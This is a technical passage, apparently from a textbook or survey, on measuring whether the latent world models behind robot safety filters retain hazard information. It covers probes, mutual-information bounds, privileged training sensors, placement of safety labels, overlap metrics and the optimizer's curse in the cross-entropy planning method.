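Analysing the training loss shows which hazards an encoder may drop, but only measurement can show whether a particular trained encoder has dropped one, or whether the sensors registered it at all. The tester defines the hazard by what happens in the world, collects labelled trajectories that the encoder has not seen, and trains a small network, called a *probe*, to predict the label from the current latent state. The tester then rolls the model forward and checks whether it predicts the failure.

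*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the first version of the study, used the pan of wax and a simulated vehicle. The revised version added the bottle of rice and sorted the failures into estimation gaps and prediction gaps.

### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

A world model has an *estimation gap* if its latent state does not determine whether the system is safe now. It has a *prediction gap* if its latent state can represent a failure that has happened but the model cannot predict one in advance.

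The wax task has an estimation gap because the latent state from the ordinary camera does not show how close the wax is to overheating. In each trial, the arm held the pan over the hotplate until the filter stepped in. The camera-only filter failed to lift the pan in 85% of its 20 trials. With so few trials, its true lift rate could be anywhere from 4% to 39%, but the range for the filter with an added infrared camera starts at 80%.

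A filter without temperature data can lift the pan too late, and the simulated vehicle suggests why. The vehicle starts at rest on a hot plate and fails if its heat passes 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The infrared image shows the heat at every moment, while the ordinary image shows a burn only after the vehicle has left the plate. A filter trained on both images accelerated the vehicle off the plate in time. The camera-only filter's backup action, which is meant to keep the vehicle safe, held it on the plate until it burned, because failures appeared in the training images only when vehicles left. Kim and colleagues had trained the whole world model on both images and failure labels, but labels cannot make an encoder keep information that the images do not contain.

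In the rice task, a spill is easier to detect than to predict. Once rice is on the table, it is visible in the camera images, and the classifier that reads the latent state can detect it. Before the arm tilts the bottle, the images do not show whether the bottle is full or empty. Kim and colleagues found that, for many action sequences that led to a spill, the camera-only model predicted a lower spill probability than the model with touch did.

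The gap a tester finds depends partly on the label. In the rice task, the camera-only latent state passes if the label records whether rice is on the table now, but fails if it records whether tilting the bottle now would cause a spill. A tester who labels only failures that have already happened would therefore need the rollout step to discover the problem.

### Labels and held-out trajectories

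The hazard label should come from an instrument that does not share the weakness of the sensors under test. Kim and colleagues labeled the wax as overheated when its average brightness in the infrared image passed 0.75, and they used that label even for the model that never received infrared images. If they had labeled the wax by whether it looked melted to the ordinary camera, the labels would have agreed with the camera-only model and hidden the estimation gap. For the rice, they counted a spill when more than five grains landed on the table.

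The label also has to cover what follows the action. Mootz and colleagues labeled an action in their maze a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during any of the action's pushes or the braking after them. An action that leaves the ball moving too fast to stop therefore counts as a hazard before the ball has hit anything. They separately marked the hazards that would not have existed without the block, which made it possible to see how badly one filter did on them.

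The data must show whether the action being tested is hazardous. A trip in which the delivery robot takes the detour doesn't show what would have happened at the glass door, so the tester needs either recorded trips through the door or an independent record of who was standing behind it.

The trajectories have to be new to the encoder, because it may keep details of its training scenes that it would drop from other scenes. The tester should split the probe's training and test data by whole trajectory, never by single frame. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a probe trained on one frame can score well on the next by recognising the scene. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) split 1,000 recorded episodes this way and used 80% of them to train the probe. Mootz and colleagues went further and generated their last 1,000 episodes,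 for calibration and testing, after they had fixed all models and settings.

For the same reason, the amount of evidence depends on the number of hazardous runs, not the number of frames. In the simulated vehicle task, Kim and colleagues had 4,000 new trajectories and kept 400 for the final measurement. On the real robot they had 40, and used 32 to train the probe, four to calibrate it and four to measure the result. Even if all four of those last runs had ended in overheating, a probe that misses half of all such runs would have a one in 16 chance of catching every one. To rule out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 60 hazardous runs with no misses. The hardware scores below are therefore rough, and the simulated ones deserve more weight.

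### Why accuracy misleads, and what to measure instead

Accuracy is a poor score for a probe when hazards are uncommon. A person stands behind the glass door on 10% of the delivery robot's trips. A probe on the merged latent state cannot distinguish those trips from the others, but it is right on 90% of all trips if it always predicts "nobody there". Kim and colleagues therefore measured how much the probe's input reduces uncertainty about the safety label.

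Let $Y$ be the label and $X$ the input. The uncertainty about $Y$ before anyone looks at $X$ is its entropy,

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y).$$

For the delivery robot this is $0.1\log_2 10 + 0.9\log_2(1/0.9)$, or 0.469 bits. The *mutual information* between input and label is the part of this uncertainty that the input removes:

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X), \qquad H(Y\mid X) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 P(Y\mid X)\right].$$

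The difficulty is that $P(Y \mid X)$, the true probability of each label given the input, is unknown. The tester has only the probe's estimate of it, $Q(Y \mid X)$. Putting $Q$ in place of $P$ gives the cross-entropy,

$$H(P,Q) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 Q(Y\mid X)\right],$$

which the tester can estimate by averaging over the test data. The cross-entropy exceeds the true remaining uncertainty by

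$$H(P,Q) - H(Y\mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(Y\mid X)}{Q(Y\mid X)}\right] = D(P\,\|\,Q).$$

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is never negative. The logarithm is concave, so $-D(P\,\|\,Q)$, the average of $\log_2 (Q/P)$, is at most the logarithm of the average of $Q/P$, and that average is at most 1. Substituting into the definition of mutual information gives

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(P,Q) + D(P\,\|\,Q) \;\geq\; H(Y) - H(P,Q).$$

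The right-hand side is the Barber-Agakov lower bound on the mutual information. An imperfect probe lowers this bound, and the estimate can exceed the true information only through sampling error on a small test set. Dividing by $H(Y)$ normalizes the result, so 1 means that the input completely determines the label.

The table applies the bound to the delivery robot. The third probe reads a blurred image, detects 80% of the people, and raises a false alarm on 5% of the empty doorways.

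| Probe | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | Lower bound (bits) | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged latent state, always answers 10% | 90% | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| Merged latent state, always answers 1% | 90% | 0.677 | −0.208 | −0.44 |
| Blurred image | 93.5% | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.46 |
| Latent state that keeps the person | 100% | 0 | 0.469 | 1 |

The blurred image improves accuracy by only 3.5 points over a blind guess, although it supplies almost half of the missing information. In the second row, the probe's overconfidence makes the bound negative. True mutual information cannot be negative, so a negative bound only means that the probe's probabilities are badly calibrated. To reduce this problem, Kim and colleagues used separate calibration data to rescale the probe's outputs before computing the bound.

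Their measurements follow the same pattern. They trained a linear probe on each encoder's output, keeping the encoder frozen so that training the probe could not change it.

| Input | Vehicle: accuracy | Vehicle: normalized information | Wax: accuracy | Wax: normalized information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 0.864 | 0.182 | 0.870 | 0.221 |
| Infrared | 0.982 | 0.909 | 0.969 | 0.801 |
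| Both | 0.981 | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.853 |

On the wax task, the ordinary camera removes only about a fifth of the uncertainty, though its accuracy of 0.870 seems fairly good. The increase in the fraction of uncertainty removed, from 0.221 to 0.853, matches the difference in how the two filters behaved much better than the increase in accuracy, from 0.870 to 0.979.

In the vehicle task, infrared alone scores 0.909, slightly higher than the 0.903 for both cameras together. Adding an input cannot reduce the available information about the hazard, so the drop must come from the encoder, the probe or the limited data. A difference this small does not show that infrared alone is better.

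A low score on an encoder's output does not show whether the sensor or the encoder is at fault. To separate them, the tester can train a fresh network on the raw sensor data with the same labels. An encoder cannot add information about the hazard that its input lacks, so if the fresh network succeeds and the probe on the latent state fails, the encoder has probably dropped the hazard. If both fail, the sensor is the main suspect. Mootz and colleagues could blame the encoder in their maze because a separate network did recover the block from the same images. (They also compared pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard and measured the overlap between safe and hazardous records, two tests that help in choosing where safety labels enter the model.)

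Both networks need the same history the model receives in use, since a single image does not show speed. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cut the input of two world models from three images to one, the probe's error on speeds rose to about 30% above that of a control probe trained on shuffled targets.

### Rolling the model forward

A latent state can encode the hazard perfectly even when the latent dynamics predict the wrong next state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider constructed such a case in CartPole, the earlier cart-and-pole example, by using the true simulator state as the latent state and adding noise only to the predicted transitions. Probes recovered the state perfectly at every noise level, but the planner's reward fell as the noise grew.

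Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider propose a separate measure, *latent rollout consistency*. The model starts from the beginning of a recorded episode, receives the recorded actions but no new observations, and predicts the latent state some steps ahead. The tester compares this prediction with the latent state that the encoder produces from the actual observations, and a perfect match scores 100%. One of their models, a version of the planning agent TD-MPC2 that received images and true speeds, scored only 5% after 30 steps, even though a probe recovered speeds with under 2% of the control's error and the agent earned a reward of 865, against 878 for a version trained on the true state. They suggest that the agent's policy and value networks may compensate for the poor predictions. A safety filter that judges an action by simulating its consequences has no similar way to compensate.

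For a safety check, the most useful rollouts replay action sequences that actually ended in failure. The tester counts how many the model predicts to be safe. Each rollout has to extend past the moment of failure, or there is no failure to detect. *ContactGuard* (2026), a failure monitor for robot grasping, starts its prediction a few steps before the gripper closes and applies a linear probe to the latent state predicted for shortly after the planned closure, when success or failure is more likely to show.

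A score computed over all rollouts can hide a gap between two models' predictions. Kim and colleagues rolled the rice models forward 16 steps and scored them with F1, a measure that combines missed and false detections, here with "safe" as the class to detect. The camera-only model scored 0.988 and the model with touch 0.991. The two models disagreed on about 1% of the rollouts, and in those the camera-only model was wrong 75% of the time and the model with touch 25%. Someone who read only the F1 scores would have concluded that touch added almost nothing. The large difference appeared when Kim and colleagues poured from a full bottle 50 times and compared the models' predictions for the sequences that spilled.

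### Extra sensors during training

The best remedy for a hazard that the sensors miss is a better sensor on the robot. When that costs too much, an extra sensor used only during training can still help. Researchers call information that is available only during training *privileged*. Kim and colleagues, for example, trained their wax model to reconstruct infrared images from ordinary ones.

The model's filter lifted the pan every time with the ordinary camera alone, and the rollout test is consistent with that result. The model predicted future safety over 16 steps with an F1 score of 0.943, close to the 0.986 of the model with both cameras. But its normalized information about the current label was 0.15, no better than before, because training cannot add temperature information to an image that doesn't show it.

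The filter with infrared only in training intervened earlier and less consistently than the filter with both cameras. The failure threshold was a brightness of 0.75 in the infrared image. The filter with both cameras intervened at an average brightness of 0.695 (standard deviation 0.073). The filter with infrared only in training intervened at an average of 0.522 (standard deviation 0.208), so it often interrupted heating that was still harmless. Kim and colleagues could not establish whether the improvement came from a better latent state or better dynamics, and they say it remains unclear how best to inject missing safety information.

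In the delivery robot example, this remedy should work if the door is glass and the encoder drops information about the person, because a motion sensor behind the door during training would push the encoder to keep what the camera already sees. If the door is wooden, the model can learn from the same sensor only that one trip in ten goes badly, and perhaps to recognize a visible clue such as a light under the door. The robot should then take the detour, but it would also take it on the nine harmless trips.

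*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses privileged information more heavily. It trains two world models side by side, one from a small camera image and one from privileged information such as the simulator's true state. An alignment loss pulls the camera model's latent state towards a richer one computed from both sources. The networks that predict reward and safety cost also receive the privileged state. In deployment, only the camera model and the policy run.

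On simulated navigation tasks, this agent met its safety limits with almost no violations and earned more reward than SafeDreamer, a similar method without privileged information. It took 28% longer to train than SafeDreamer, while a rival method that also uses privileged information took 69% longer. When Huang and colleagues removed the alignment loss but kept the other components that used privileged information, most of the gain disappeared, which suggests that changing the latent state matters more than training with better-informed critics. A method that trained a camera-only agent to copy a teacher with full information did badly because the agent could not see what the teacher's decisions depended on. Huang and colleagues also report that privileged information did not help on every task.

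Their theoretical argument for safety is weaker than these results. They prove that the best achievable value is at least as high when the agent knows the true state, apply the same inequality to safety costs, and conclude that an agent without privileged information underestimates risk. The inequality arises because the informed agent may choose a different action in each true state. For one fixed action, it becomes an equality. The merged delivery robot cannot tell the dangerous trips from the others, but its estimate of the chance of a collision at the door, 0.1, equals the average over the true states, $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0$.

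### Calibrated caution

Kim and colleagues addressed the prediction gap in the rice task without changing the model. They used conformal calibration to set the filter's threshold from recorded spills. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the camera-only model, which had predicted low probabilities for many real spills. The camera-only filter therefore has to stop any pour with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more.

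Calibration kept spills near the intended rate for both filters, but the camera-only filter then refused most pours from an empty bottle, because calibration did not help that filter tell a full bottle from an empty one. The 95% interval for the share of harmless pours allowed was 9% to 32% with the camera alone and 45% to 73% with touch, so the two intervals do not overlap. Even with touch, the filter stopped 40% of the harmless pours.

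### What a probe result leaves open

A probe may fail because it is too weak, even if the latent state carries the hazard. Suppose a latent state stores two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the hazard is present exactly when they are equal. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe, which can only add up weighted inputs, finds no information about the hazard, while a small nonlinear network reads it perfectly. Real latent states have milder versions of this problem. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a linear probe recovered the angle of a pushed block less well from its model than from an older one, although a small nonlinear probe recovered the physical state better from the new model. In a controlled case, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state through an invertible nonlinear function, which loses no information. Linear probes did poorly on the result,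 while nonlinear probes were perfect.

The mutual-information bound has the same limitation, because it is a lower bound. A high value is evidence that the information is there, but a value near zero shows only that this probe, trained on this much data, did not recover it. The wax result of 0.221 comes from a linear probe trained on 32 trajectories, so on its own it does not show that the ordinary camera misses the hazard. That conclusion is better supported because the same kind of probe did well on infrared, there is a physical reason to expect the ordinary camera to fail, and the filter then left the pan on the hotplate.

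A tester whose probe fails should try a nonlinear probe and more data before concluding that the latent state doesn't carry the hazard. However, a larger probe may memorise its training examples. A useful check is to train the same probe on shuffled labels and test it on new trajectories, where it should score no better than a blind guess. If it scores better, the training and test sets probably contain data from the same runs.

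A successful probe shows that the latent state contains the information, but not that a planner or filter uses it. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four working versions of a world model on a block-pushing task. Linear probes recovered the state, actions and goal about equally well from all four, with the share of variance explained differing by at most about 0.03, but planning success ranged from 49% to 93%. On a navigation task in *LeWorldModel* (2026), the model with equal or better probe scores planned worse.

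A high average score can also hide the fact that the latent state omits one kind of hazard. Suppose ten in every hundred of the delivery robot's trips are dangerous, of which nine involve a standing person and one involves a child sitting on the floor. If the latent state records every standing person but none of the sitting children, a perfectly calibrated probe would still be right on 99% of trips and reach a normalized information of 0.83, close to the best score in the wax experiment (0.853). A tester should therefore compute the score separately for each kind of hazard, with enough runs of each.

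We can compute separate scores only for hazards that someone thought to label. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that latent filters can confidently classify risky, unfamiliar situations as safe. If no child sat behind the door in any recorded trip, the probe can score a perfect 1 without being tested on that hazard.

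## Choosing where safety labels enter the model

When the sensors register a hazard but the encoder drops it, designers usually use safety labels to get the information to the safety filter. They can use the labels to train a classifier on top of a finished world model, add them to the world model's training loss, or use them to train a second encoder that runs beside the world model. The choice determines whether the labels can change what the filter's latent state contains.

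In the delivery robot example, a classifier added to the finished model can only give every trip a 10% risk. Including safety labels in the training loss would push the encoder to keep information about the person. Alternatively, a second encoder could learn to recognise the person from the camera image while the planner keeps using its four places.

### A classifier on a frozen world model

The simplest design trains the world model without labels, freezes it, and fits a small network that predicts the label from the latent state. The planner behaves exactly as before, and the filter can still use the latent dynamics to look ahead. If the definition of the hazard changes, only the small network has to be retrained. The small network also needs less data than the world model, so only some of the recordings need labels. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, trained a world model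 for a robot arm on 1,300 recorded trajectories and labelled 300 of them.

This design suits a latent state from which a probe has already recovered the hazard.

### Labels in the world model's training loss

In the joint design, the world model has to predict the safety label along with its other targets, so the training loss rises if the encoder drops information about a labelled hazard. The planner and the filter then share one latent state. Unlike in the other two designs, the planner itself can learn to avoid the hazard instead of relying on the filter to intervene.

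*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) introduces Safe SLAC, which extends the stochastic latent actor-critic, an algorithm that learns to act from a latent state. Safe SLAC's latent model predicts both rewards and safety violations, and a separate network, the safety critic, helps train a safe policy.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) extends DreamerV3 in a similar way. Its world model reconstructs the observation and predicts the reward and a cost, which is typically 1 when the agent collides with something and 0 otherwise. On five simulated navigation tasks with camera input, one version of the agent earned rewards similar to those of LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, at 94.3% lower cost. It is hard to say how much of this came from the cost term in the loss, because the agent also plans and weighs costs differently.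 Huang and colleagues found that the reconstruction loss and the size of the latent state both had a large effect on how far the cost fell, which suggests the cost label alone was not enough.

They set the limit on predicted cost at 2 per episode instead of 0, because errors in the cost model can give even a completely safe state a small positive cost. With a limit of 0, the planner might have found no acceptable plan.

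SafeDreamer gives the observation, reward and cost terms the same weight of 1, but they can still influence the encoder by very different amounts. Suppose a label marks a hazard on one trip in ten. Encoding that hazard can reduce the label loss by at most the label's entropy, which is 0.325 in natural-log units. In the earlier example with the puddle and the shifting light, reconstructing the light perfectly reduced the squared error by about 82. An encoder with room for only one of the two would keep the light unless the label had a weight of more than about 250. The numbers differ in a real model, but a designer who adds a label term still has to check that the encoder responded to it.

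(A safety-readout loss, which is a term of this kind, also matters for carrying a proof over from the cart-and-pole model to the real system.)

### A separate safety encoder

The remaining design leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the safety labels. The encoder's latent state only has to represent safety information, and adding the encoder cannot make the planner's predictions worse.

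In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate how many steps remain before an agent reaches an unsafe state. They added its output to the agent's other features to keep agents that learn by trial and error from becoming overly cautious. In a small island world where falling into the water ends the episode, an agent without safety information learned to move back and forth between two or three squares near its start and rarely reached the goal. An agent that also received the distance to the nearest water explored the island and learned the best route. That test used the true distance, but in the full method the network learns from the number of steps the agent took before a failure, so its labels depend on how the agent behaved.

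Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, measured how much a filter gains when safety training can change its encoder. They took image encoders that other groups had trained on large image collections and either froze them, training only the safety value on top, or fine-tuned them as well, which in effect made each one a separate safety encoder. They ran each filter for 50 episodes per task and averaged the number of failure states per episode. The table gives the results for DINO-CLS, a compact summary vector from the image encoder DINOv2, which performed consistently well.

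| Simulated task | No filter: failures, tasks completed | Frozen encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid puts an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl | 4.98, 36% | 1.28, 34% | 0.42, 44% |
| Car avoids two obstacles | 8.18, 98% | 4.96, 98% | 0.60, 98% |
| Wheeled robot reaches a goal among hazards | 61.06, 100% | 48.62, 44% | 30.68, 26% |

Fine-tuning raised the number of failures for only two of the 18 combinations of encoder and task. In the last task, however, the filter stopped the robot from reaching its goal in more than half of the episodes even before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning reduced the number of completed runs for five of the six encoders.

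Fine-tuning the encoder also leaves it mismatched with the world model, whose latent dynamics learned to predict the old encoder's output. Training a world model took one to two days for each task and encoder, so Tabbara and colleagues had the fine-tuned filters judge a proposed action directly from the current latent state, without predicting the next one. On the humanoid and wheeled-robot tasks, this generally led to fewer failures than a frozen encoder with a one-step prediction.

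Recognising danger and predicting motion can require different encoders. On the humanoid task, a filter using the frozen encoder R3M had 1.88 failures per episode when it judged actions directly and 8.14 when it used predictions. With a longer DINOv2 representation, which keeps a vector for each image patch, the filter had 3.52 failures when it judged actions directly and 1.86 when it used predictions. This representation supported some of the best failure classifiers but did not produce the safest filter on any task. A good classification score therefore does not guarantee that a filter built on the same encoder will work well.

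In most of these tasks, the robot's own sensors supplied its speed. Without them, a separate encoder would need several past images or a recurrent world model's memory to estimate speed.

### Counting the overlap

Measuring how often a latent state mixes safe and hazardous cases helps in choosing between the designs. Searching recorded data directly for merged states doesn't work well, because a neural encoder gives almost every image a slightly different latent vector. Recorded transitions therefore almost never lie on exactly the same fiber, even when their latent states differ by too little for a useful filter to rely on.

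Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. They call the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard the *overlap*. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards, the overlap is

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \geq 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

The actions need grouping too, because the same state can be safe under one action and hazardous under another.

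The overlap $D_0$ is the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter can refuse if it accepts or refuses each cell as a whole and accepts no recorded hazard. Such a filter must refuse every cell with $b_j \geq 1$, along with the safe transitions in those cells, which make up a share $D_0$ of all safe transitions. Refusing only those cells reaches the minimum, and refusing other cells as well cannot reduce the share.

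A small count shows how this works, and how much a single record can matter.

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards | Decision if no hazard may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | Accept |
| B | 50 | 1 | Refuse |
| C | 10 | 9 | Refuse |

The filter refuses 60 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 60%. Of these, 50 are in cell B, which the filter refuses because of one hazard that might be a labelling mistake. A filter that accepted cell B would refuse only 10% of the safe transitions but would miss one hazard in ten.

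The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. It is 100% with a single cell and zero with a cell for every transition, whatever the encoder. An overlap figure therefore means little by itself, but it is useful for comparing latent states on the same data with the same number of cells. The bound applies only to the recorded data, since a new hazard can fall in a cell that has been safe so far.

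### The block in the maze

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare the three designs in their maze, where only the camera detects the block. They recorded 3,000 episodes of random actions, and 16.8% of the transitions were hazardous.

The first design was a world model trained without labels, using next-latent prediction and endpoint inverse dynamics. Joint training added a term for predicting the safety label, with a weight of 1. The separate encoder was a smaller convolutional network that learned to predict the label and the ball's braking time. The same small classifier was then trained on each latent state, and its threshold was set by conformal calibration at a miss rate of 2%.

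Mootz and colleagues drew 600 paired scenes at random from 1,794 candidates. The scenes in each pair differed only in the block, so they directly tested whether each latent state represented it.

| Measure | Classifier on frozen model | Labels in the model's loss | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, 100 latent cells | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Paired scenes told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
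| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached with the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in a wall contact | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending in a block contact | 3% | 1% | 1% |

All three filters met the 2% target for hazards overall, within the test's sampling error. However, the filter on the frozen model accepted more than five times as many block hazards as the filter on the separate encoder, and it refused nearly twice as many safe actions.

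The distances between paired scenes show how little the world model's latent states depended on the block's position. Mootz and colleagues divided the typical distance between the two scenes of a pair by the typical distance between hazardous scenes from different pairs. The ratio was 0.000012 for the frozen model, 0.011 for joint training and 0.88 for the separate encoder. Moving the block barely changed the latent state under the frozen model or joint training, but it changed the separate encoder's latent state almost as much as switching to an unrelated scene.

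The overlap correctly distinguished the separate encoder from the other two options, but it did not rank those two correctly. Joint training had a slightly lower overlap than the frozen model, but its filter refused slightly more safe actions. The overlap also overstates how many safe actions a trained classifier has to refuse, because a classifier can make different decisions within a cell. On the separate encoder's latent state, a filter with one decision per cell refused 42–44% of safe actions in new data, while the classifier refused 16.1%.

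The separate encoder had a larger advantage when the allowed rate of missed hazards was lower. At 0.2%, its filter refused 28% of safe actions, while the other two refused 67% and 64%. At 20%, all three refused about 4%.

Mootz and colleagues ran the planner with each filter. With the separate-encoder filter, it reached 72% of the reachable goals, as many as with no filter. The other filters stopped the planner before it reached most of its goals. Without a filter, 37% of all episodes ended in a wall contact and 11% in a block contact.

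### How far the maze result carries

The separate encoder reached goals most often but had more wall contacts than the other filters, about nine in 150 episodes compared with two at most. Part of the difference is probably that the other filters more often stopped the ball altogether, which kept it away from the walls. The planner reached neither a goal nor an obstacle in 61% of the episodes with the frozen model's filter and 68% with joint training, compared with 22% with the separate encoder. Even so, a designer who cares only about contacts would not choose the separate encoder based on these figures. Block contacts occurred in only one to five episodes per filter, which is too few to rank the designs.

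The conformal bound does not settle the question either, because Mootz and colleagues calibrated it on random actions, not on actions chosen by a planner. They leave extending it to planned actions for future work.

The ranking also depends on how the three designs were built. The separate encoder had a different architecture from the other two, a much shorter latent state (20 numbers instead of 192) and an additional training target, the braking time. Any of these differences could have helped it, regardless of where the labels entered. The separate encoder was trained three times but the other two designs only once each, and all the results come from one maze and one kind of world model.

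Joint training may not have been tested fairly. The ball's position and speed already reveal most wall hazards, so encoding the block improved the label term only a little, and Mootz and colleagues tried only one weight for that term. They also planned with the original world model in every run, so the planner could not have used the jointly trained latent state to steer around the block.

The separate encoder had the lowest overlap with both 50 and 200 latent cells. With 50 cells, its overlap was 52–54%, while the frozen model and joint training were at or near 100%. With 200 cells, its overlap was 37%, compared with 84–86% for the frozen model and 78–81% for joint training.

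The refusal rates partly reflect how easily a small classifier can use each latent state. The same classifier refused 55.6% of safe actions when given only the ball's position and speed, but 30.2% when given the frozen model's latent state, even though both inputs lacked the block. Mootz and colleagues say their numbers do not show how well the best possible classifier would perform on each latent state.

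None of the three designs helps with a hazard that the sensors never register, such as a person behind a wooden door.

### Hazards that nobody labelled

All three designs depend on someone having labelled the hazard. The separate encoder depends on this most because it learns only from labels, so nothing in its training makes it keep other information. If the delivery robot's labels never cover a child sitting on the floor, the separate encoder may discard information about the child even when the child appears in the camera image. A world model that reconstructs images might still keep that information, by chance or because it has spare capacity.

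*AnySafe* lets a user specify a hazard after training by showing the filter an image of it. Agrawal and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that sweeps small objects across a table. The user supplies a picture of objects in a forbidden region, and the filter keeps the arm from sweeping objects there. The user can later forbid a different region by supplying another picture, without retraining.

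The world model encodes the forbidden image, and a small network called a projector maps this latent state and the current one into a space where similar failures lie close together. The system counts the current state as a failure if the cosine similarity between the two projected vectors is above a threshold. Agrawal and colleagues train one safety value for all such constraints by picking images at random from the world model's training data and treating each as the thing to avoid.

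The projector still needs labels, but they describe similarity rather than a particular hazard. For a simulated car, the similarity label decreased as the distance between the car's positions in two images grew. For the arm, the label came from the positions of the objects in the image. On the car, the safety value classified safe and unsafe states with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.942 across 50 forbidden images, compared with 0.965 for a filter that Agrawal and colleagues trained for one fixed region. Balanced accuracy fell to 0.755 when raw similarity in the world model's latent state replaced the projector.

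*AnySafe* compared its filter on the real arm with three filters that each protected one fixed region. Given an image of a region between two of these, its filter detected the danger and none of the fixed filters did. Similarity between DINOv2 features without a projector again gave poor results.

Training a latent state only on labels can discard information that a safety filter needs. In one comparison, the safety value took the projected vectors as input instead of the world model's latent state. The backup policy then kept the car safe from only 50.4% of the safe starting points, compared with 92.4% for the standard version. The similarity labels concerned only the car's position, so the projector had dropped its heading. Position is enough to recognise that the car has entered a forbidden place, but a filter also needs the heading to predict whether the car will reach one.

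*AnySafe* also depends on the world model's encoder keeping information about the hazard. Suppose someone shows the delivery robot a picture of a person in the doorway. The encoder keeps only the robot's position, so this picture and one of an empty doorway have the same latent state and a similarity of 1, the maximum. The filter therefore forbids both equally, and raising the threshold enough to permit the empty doorway would also permit the occupied one. The same would happen with the frozen world model in the maze, where a picture of the ball heading for the block has almost the same latent state as one with the block somewhere else.

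Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their method adapts only to the kinds of images the world model was trained on and needs detailed similarity labels. A projector that learned from the positions of objects on a table was not trained to recognise a spilled liquid or a hand. Someone also has to think of a hazard before they can supply a picture of it.

A designer who expects new hazards can give the filter both the planner's latent state and a separate safety latent state. The filter then confuses two states only if both encoders merge them, so it benefits from the safety labels and keeps whatever else the world model retained. It may need more labelled data to use the longer input well, and neither Mootz and colleagues nor Agrawal and colleagues tested this combination.

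## Planning without letting the planner exploit the model's errors

Even when the latent state retains information about a hazard, a planner can choose a harmful plan because some of the model's predictions are wrong. If the planner chose action sequences at random, it would run into these errors only as often as they occur. But it searches for the sequence with the best predicted outcome, which favors sequences that work and also sequences whose results the model wrongly predicts to be good. A longer search can therefore end with a worse plan, since it may find more of these errors.

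### The cross-entropy method step by step

Most of the latent planners discussed so far use the cross-entropy method. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, set out its steps for a planner that has to reach a goal image:

1. Encode the current image as $z_0$ and the goal image as $z_g$.
2. Start with a Gaussian distribution over action sequences of length $H$.
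3. Draw 300 sequences from it.
4. Roll each sequence through the latent dynamics and compute its cost, $\|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2$, where $\hat z_H$ is the predicted final latent state.
5. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, called the *elites*.
6. Replace the mean and covariance of the Gaussian with those of the elites.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for 30 rounds and return the final mean as the plan.

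The search scores 9,000 sequences using only two real observations, the images in step 1. Many systems also *replan*, meaning that the robot carries out part of the plan, takes a new image and searches again. The new image corrects some of the earlier error.

### Why the best-looking plan is often a mispredicted one

Suppose 100 candidate plans have the same true cost, and the model's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which is the one with the most negative error. On average, that error is about $2.5\sigma$ below zero. If every plan has a true cost of 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the chosen plan has a predicted cost of about 0.75 on average, but its true cost is still 1.

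With 300 candidates, the average underestimate grows to about 2.9 standard deviations. The cross-entropy method averages the 30 best candidates out of 300, which reduces the underestimate to about 1.75 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler named this bias the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Real candidates also differ in true cost. If the true costs have variance $\sigma_c^2$ and the errors are independent of them, then the share of a difference in predicted cost that carries over to the true costs is, on average,

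$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the errors. In the first round, the candidates range from useless to good, so $\sigma_c^2$ is large and the ranking is mostly right. Later candidates resemble one another, and the errors decide more of the ranking. Tian and colleagues measured this share by executing 50 candidates from a single round of the search on their Wall task, in which an agent has to get through a door. It was 85% in round 10 and 44% in round 20. In the simple model above, the spread of the errors would have grown from about 0.4 times the spread of the true costs to about 1.1 times.

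Independent model errors of equal size explain why a plan performs worse than predicted, but on average they would not make plans found later in the search worse than earlier ones. Later plans get worse only if the errors are larger in some regions than in others, so that the search drifts towards actions for which the model is most optimistic.

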